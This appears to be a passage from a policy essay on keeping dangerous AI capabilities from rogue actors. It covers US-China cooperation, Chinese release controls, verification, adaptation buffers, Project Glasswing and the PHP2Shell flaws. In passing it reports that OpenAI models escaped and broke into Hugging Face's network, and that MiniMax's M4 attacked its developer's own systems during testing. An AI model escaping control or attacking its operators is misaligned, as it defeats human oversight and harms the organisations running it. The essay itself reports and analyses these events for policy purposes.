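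Chips give states some of the same advantage in controlling the largest AI training runs that they have in controlling nuclear weapons. Once many companies can reproduce a capability, or one has published it, the situation looks more like encryption in 1999. An agreement has the best chance of working after the training run and before the capability spreads, and for hacking that period has been short.

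Even the comparison between chips and uranium is less encouraging than it looks. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep uranium from other countries, but Washington uses chip controls to hold back China, the country whose cooperation it most needs to prevent AI misuse.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, also points to the shared belief that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. That belief made governments willing to police their own companies, and it is one part of the nuclear system that AI governance could copy without relying on a scarce material.

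### Why the United States and China might cooperate

Nearly all the leading models come from these two countries, and both have power grids, banks and hospitals that a terrorist or criminal could attack. A biological weapon released in either country could infect people in the other. Neither government has to trust the other to see these risks, and keeping a capability from terrorists doesn't require either government to give it up.

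The Brookings collection came out of an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In it, Kyle Chan proposes common US-Chinese guidelines for what models should refuse in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that an attacker can't switch to a model from the country with weaker rules. He also suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models and set up an emergency channel.

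The emergency channel would matter most if attackers made an attack look like the other government's work. An accident could also lead one government to blame the other wrongly. If the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's, Beijing might have suspected the American government for days.

Sharing information about suspects is riskier. A government could label dissidents as malicious users and ask for their conversations. A description of a successful jailbreak would also help the other side's spies. The two countries could start with anonymized descriptions of methods that developers have already blocked.

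Qi Haotian accepts Chan's general approach, provided that cooperation deals with specific dangers, grows in small steps and leaves room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. He opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Zheng doubts that two countries can solve the problem alone and wants their agreements to become the basis for wider ones through the United Nations. O'Hanlon thinks controls will probably succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, a condition that neither government is close to meeting.

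Others disagree about how ambitious US-China cooperation should be. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want technical experts to compare tests and safeguards regularly, without bargaining. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development and, modestly, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander cite both ideas but consider them premature while there is so little trust.

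Their approach is the most likely to survive a period of tension between the two states, because it involves no deal that either side could accuse the other of breaking. But without a deal, it can't stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. The early nuclear suppliers went further by adopting common rules, which worked because every exporter knew its competitors had accepted them too.

### What official talks had produced by December 2026

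The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Zheng blames differing views of the threat and the change of government in Washington. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

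Interest revived after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The summit also created a trade board, but AI, advanced chips and export controls fall outside the board's work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

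During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments established an AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out their nearly identical official statements. Both mention "risks and benefits", but neither passage defines an incident or repeats the promise about non-state actors. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

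Bessent was more positive before the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement could prevent a disaster, but it does nothing to stop terrorists from getting AI models.

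The incident channel is the most useful result so far for dealing with misuse, if somebody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials on both sides would need to practise using the AI channel, keep its contacts current and agree in advance on what they must report.

### How China controls the release of its own models

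In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that observers who heard only the call for open source misread him, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance open release against tight control.

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and agents. DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed controls would cover transferring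 the technology or running it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app.

Intentionally or not, that puts the stricter control on published weights, where it matters most for nonproliferation. Registration gives officials a chance to stop a release. But the aim seems to be keeping valuable technology under Chinese control, so a completed registration isn't evidence that anyone tested whether the model could help with weapons.

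Some companies have become more cautious too. On 8 December, Ma (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax had restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model. Approved Chinese research institutions will get those abilities separately. In tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and it attacked MiniMax's own systems. The week before, DeepSeek had announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

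The companies chose these restrictions themselves, without any agreement requiring them, and the restrictions may achieve as little as Moonshot's cut to its hacking data seems to have. Still, developers in both countries decided within days of each other that code-breaking was too dangerous to give to everyone.

### What each government could check

Governments often treat verification as a single problem, but some promises about AI are much easier to check than others.

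| Promise | How a rival could check | What it might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't publish certain weights | Watch download sites and test new models | Private copies; a breach is permanent |
| Make hosted models refuse dangerous requests | Buy access and test them | Special versions for selected customers |
| Protect weights from theft | Inspect buildings, staff procedures and computers | Almost anything outside the inspected site |
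| Stay below a limit on training | Count chips and examine training records | Hidden chips and more efficient methods |

American and British officials could check the first two promises for most Chinese models now, much as they tested Kimi K3. Chinese officials would find it harder to test American ones, since Anthropic bans sales to China. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and that Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions. A neutral laboratory that both governments trusted could test models for each side, but someone would first have to create it.

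Inspecting security is much more intrusive. An inspector who learns how a company protects its weights also learns how to steal them, so neither government is likely to allow such inspections soon.

Limits on training would require knowing where the chips are, perhaps through the location checks now before Congress. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should also save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. A developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat short parts of it to check whether one snapshot led to the next. The developer would have to explain any mismatch. The method is suited to runs on thousands of chips, and it would almost certainly miss a terrorist group fine-tuning a published model on eight chips.

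### A list, a market and a suspicion

No joint list of dangerous capabilities exists yet. Hacking would be the hardest entry to agree on, because both governments use it for espionage and would want to keep the best tools. Code-breaking has the same problem, even though companies in both countries now restrict it. Biological weapons are a better place to start, because both countries have renounced them and neither would lose a legitimate ability by keeping expert help with dangerous viruses away from strangers. The proposed ban on publishing expert virology models could be the first item, if the two sides agreed on a threshold. They would then have to revise the list at least as often as developers release major models.

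Open-weight release also brings Chinese companies users around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict it as an attempt to weaken China's industry, and they point out that American policy encourages open models too. A rule binding both countries would hurt each less than a rule binding it alone, because companies that held back a dangerous model would lose fewer customers to rivals. The nuclear suppliers solved a similar problem in the 1970s, but only a few large contracts were at stake.

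Pan and Cheng would add rewards. Careful developers would form a club whose members get tax credits and easier trade in chips, while countries that neglected their duties would face tariffs. The idea comes from the economist William Nordhaus's work on climate agreements. It resembles the NPT, which offers civilian technology in return for restraint, and it would give China a reason to accept limits. But it would mean selling China more of the chips that Washington is trying to withhold. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such bargain because they want safety talks to survive disputes over exports.

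Suspicion may be the hardest obstacle to remove, because each side has evidence for it. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants safety rules partly to stay ahead. American officials have grounds for suspicion too, having accused six China-based companies of copying American models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

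## Using the delay to strengthen defences

Chip controls, safeguards and agreements between governments can keep a hazardous capability from rogue actors for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny rogue actors access indefinitely, but their critics expect the capability to spread anyway and think a delay is worthwhile only if hospitals, banks and power companies are harder to attack by the time it ends.

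### Denying access or preparing for the spread

Toner accepts most of the argument for denying access. AI could make hugely destructive attacks much easier, some terrorists will attempt them, and society can't reliably stop them. One successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people, so a defence that stops 99 attacks out of 100 may still not be good enough. In some fields defence may never catch up, because human lungs can't be updated the way software can.

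She rejects only the conclusion that strict, permanent nonproliferation is the answer, because such controls become more invasive and less effective as the capability gets cheaper. She would use the delay as an adaptation buffer, a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for longer, or researchers can predict a capability earlier, for example with uplift trials. A forecast made six months before a capability appears gives defenders as much extra time as six more months of secrecy, without restricting anyone.

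Supporters of permanent denial can reply that the buffer may be too short, and Toner admits this. New techniques might suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. Companies that run critical infrastructure might be too slow to change their security. If several new threats arrived within a few years, she writes, she wouldn't much like society's chances. This is a serious concession, because her strategy offers little if the buffer runs out too early. But rapid progress would also weaken permanent controls, because it would make the capability cheaper to reproduce.

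Toner and advocates of nonproliferation often disagree less in practice than it seems. When she presses them, many turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt, and she wants much the same.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI at Princeton, are more worried about state power. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give three signs that a government intervention is "extraordinary":

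- it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm;
- it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these signs it shows. The letter that shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 arguably showed all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation is brittle, because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls everywhere at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match.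 Although anyone can download these tools, defenders gained the most from them, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring, because fuzzers only find faults, while Mythos Preview could carry an attack through a whole simulated network. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

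They also concede that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government handles badly. An official can restrict a model with one letter, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes work at each of them. Any plan that relies on resilience has to be based on how fast governments and hospitals actually work.

Toner has the better argument on hacking. Anyone can now download models that do much of what Mythos Preview could do in April, so it is already too late to keep those abilities from rogue actors permanently. Long restrictions make more sense for expert help with dangerous biological viruses, because fewer people need that help and the defences take longer to build.

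### Adapting to one capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. A society can change which capabilities developers build and who gets them, as most nonproliferation measures do. It can also adapt, by reducing the harm a capability does once people have it.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into the stages of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Adaptation works on the last three. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a city's electricity supply.

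| Stage | What happens | Type of adaptation | Possible measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The group starts its attack on the electricity company | Avoidance | International cooperation to catch attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws; companies warning one another |
| Impact | Hospitals can't treat patients | Remedy | Backup generators; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

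Remedies have the advantage that a hospital's generator works whichever flaw the attackers used, and whether or not they used AI.

Bernardi and colleagues propose a cycle of three steps. A society assesses a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures whether it worked. For the electricity company, officials might first learn that a new model can attack industrial control systems. They would compare the cost of repairing old equipment with the cost of buying more generators. If they bought generators, they would test them by cutting the power in a drill. If one in five failed to start, the officials would have a new risk to assess.

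Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They warn that knowing the right response is often not enough, and point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### A hypothetical 12 months of exposure

Suppose a hazardous capability becomes available to everyone 6 months after it first appears, and defences against it take 18 months to build. Society is exposed for the difference:

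18 − 6 = 12 months

| Change | Capability spreads after | Defences ready after | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Longer delay | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Faster defence | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Both | 12 months | 12 months | None |

If defenders start work on the day the capability appears, delaying rogue actors' access by an extra month reduces exposure as much as finishing the defences a month sooner. If defenders waited six months to start, they would lose the benefit of six months of extra delay.

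The calculation also treats everybody as unprotected until the last day. In practice, protection grows gradually. If it grew at a steady rate over the 18 months, two thirds of systems would still be unprotected when the capability spread, and that share would fall to zero over the next 12 months. The total would equal 4 months with every system unprotected:

½ × ⅔ × 12 = 4 months

Three more months of delay would cut this to 2.25 months, and finishing the defences three months sooner would cut it to 2.7 months. The extra delay helps slightly more because more systems would already be safe when the attacks begin. Repairing the most important systems first would reduce the harm further without changing either date.

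The gains from faster defence can also last. A company that learns to install updates in a week instead of a month can do the same for the next threat, while governments and developers have to delay rogue actors' access to each new capability separately.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing applied this idea by giving selected defenders Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these among 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

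Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results up to May.

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers confirmed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
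| Anthropic reported high or critical flaws to maintainers, including some it hadn't checked | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired them | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the figure was low partly because many reports were recent, the industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some maintainers make repairs without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

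Companies that own their code repaired flaws faster. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, repaired more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept each repair. Extra money for open-source software would probably do more good paying people to check and fix flaws than paying for more searching.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of a flaw secret until users have installed the fix, but not afterwards.

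After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined the public ledger in which Anthropic claimed 421 repaired findings. The ledger listed 82 entries in the main international catalogue of flaws and 77 advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and VulnCheck couldn't reconcile these with the claimed total. Maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing either kind of notice, so Anthropic's figure may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it. Even 421 repairs would be few compared with the 23,019 suspected flaws of all severities that the model had reported by May.

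Glasswing still helped Mozilla repair the 271 flaws found in its software months before anyone could download a model with similar abilities. Large organisations with their own engineers used the delay well, but much open-source software still had unrepaired flaws when the first comparable open-weight models were released.

### How quickly repairs reach users

Once a repair is public, attackers can work backwards from it, so users have to install it quickly.

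WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency fix for a security flaw on 17 July 2026. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), by UT Austin's security centre, RSOC, reports that attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. Five weeks after the release, about one in five affected sites still hadn't installed the fix, according to an estimate in *wp2shell* (2026), by the hosting company Falcon Internet.

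Other suppliers have done better. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* describes a flaw in the company's software for managing web servers. cPanel released updates on 28 April, about 28 hours after confirming the flaw, and later reported that more than 98 percent of servers were running an updated version. The difference is probably partly because professional hosting companies run many of those servers, while plenty of WordPress sites belong to small businesses with no technical staff.

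Software suppliers are also releasing more patches. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in its October update (Kovacs, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, 2026). A week later, Oracle released 1,295 patches for 1,209 flaws, 95 of them critical (Kovacs, *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*, 2026). Suppliers are evidently finding more flaws before attackers can use them, but every customer has to test and install the patches.

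### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most alarming disclosures of "Black October" concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why they didn't fix it. Each possible repair risked breaking other software, few people understood that part of the code, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a full attack. Work on a repair stopped and restarted for months.

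In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks on two flaws in the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, then had the largest web hosts install fixes privately before it told the public. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that this secrecy probably saved many servers. It gave defenders a short adaptation buffer for these two flaws without restricting any AI model.

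The secrecy wasn't perfect. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the public patch. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws within a day of the fix coming out on 21 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), a report on the first five days by the security company CrowdSec, found no mass exploitation and no public attack that worked reliably on a standard PHP setup.

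The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had also seen no exploitation of the flaws at first. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were actively exploiting and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

Some of the damage came from the precautions, as Japanese banks went offline and companies and governments elsewhere took down hundreds of websites. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster doesn't show whether it had, because the biggest hosts had patched the flaws before most attackers knew about them. It was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

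The two years before the disclosure are more worrying. The developers had about two years to fix the 2024 flaw, because the first known attempts to exploit it came only days before the public repair, but they left it unfixed for most of that time. A longer delay would have helped only if someone had used it. The case also gives software projects a reason to recheck old bugs they dismissed as harmless, because AI may now be able to turn some of them into attacks.

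Many servers will stay exposed for a long time. Censys notes in its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* that PHP 8.1 and older versions will get no official fix, so anyone running a server on them has to upgrade or protect it another way. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. The foundation asks organisations that depend on PHP to help keep its security work going in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

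### Why biological defences take longer

Toner judged in April 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The 20 months from then to December 2026 are longer than the 18 months in the hypothetical case. Her suggestions include vaccines, disease detection, screening of DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment, though she presents them as a non-expert's sketch.

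Vaccines are the slowest of these. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 and designed vaccines within weeks, but the first authorisation based on a full trial came that December. Vaccinating half the world's population took about another year. A vaccine that worked against many strains could be ready before an outbreak. In May 2025 American health officials announced a programme to develop a universal flu vaccine, with trials planned for 2026 and approval for 2029. That August the US government began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which scientists can redesign unusually quickly.

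Detection is more advanced for familiar diseases. Many countries test wastewater for viruses such as polio and the one that causes COVID-19. To find an unfamiliar virus, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and has mostly been limited to pilot programmes.

Screening of DNA orders could improve fastest, because suppliers already know how to do it and some of the largest do it voluntarily. The obstacle is political. The Biden administration required screening for orders paid for with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December 2026 Microsoft was still calling for stronger checks.

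Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can act now on the later steps of a biological attack, when the attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Besides better screening, they suggest tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for ways around the controls. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Software defenders can measure their progress by counting the servers that have installed a patch. A health ministry has no similar measure of protection against a virus that doesn't exist yet, so it is harder to know when biological defences are good enough, which is a reason to keep the restrictions longer. However, masks and clean indoor air protect people from many airborne diseases, so one investment can cover several future threats.

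### When a restriction can end, and why the work starts again

A developer can lift a restriction once defenders have removed the weakness, but this is hard to confirm for an ability such as finding software flaws, because it threatens all software. One practical test is to run the restricted model again on the repaired code. If Mythos Preview searched a new version of Firefox and found almost nothing serious, an attacker with the same model would gain little against people who had installed that version. The developer would then need to know how many people had installed it.

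The restriction should end when an attack on the remaining unprotected systems could no longer cause mass harm, because their owners have cut them off from critical networks or can restore service quickly. Waiting until every old server is protected would keep the restriction in place forever.

The process starts again when a stronger model appears. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 when Mythos Preview found the 271 flaws. Some may have been in code added after the earlier search, but the large increase in flaws found suggests that Opus 4.6 had missed many of them. Repairs that protect a browser from one model may not protect it from the next. Toner notes an argument that the best models can always defend against weaker ones, and thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. Defenders still have to install the fixes that the better model produces.

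In the hypothetical case, each capability left society exposed for 12 months. If a new one appeared every 12 months, each exposure would begin just as the last one ended, and society would never be fully protected. If defenders cut their time from 18 months to 12, society would be exposed for only half of each year, and cutting it to 6 months would eliminate the exposure.

Lake quotes Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who thinks attackers' present advantage may be temporary. He suggests that an AI system running alongside a website could eventually install urgent repairs without interrupting the service. This would most help sites whose owners never update them. The AI system would need wide access to the website's server, so defenders would also have to protect the system from attackers.
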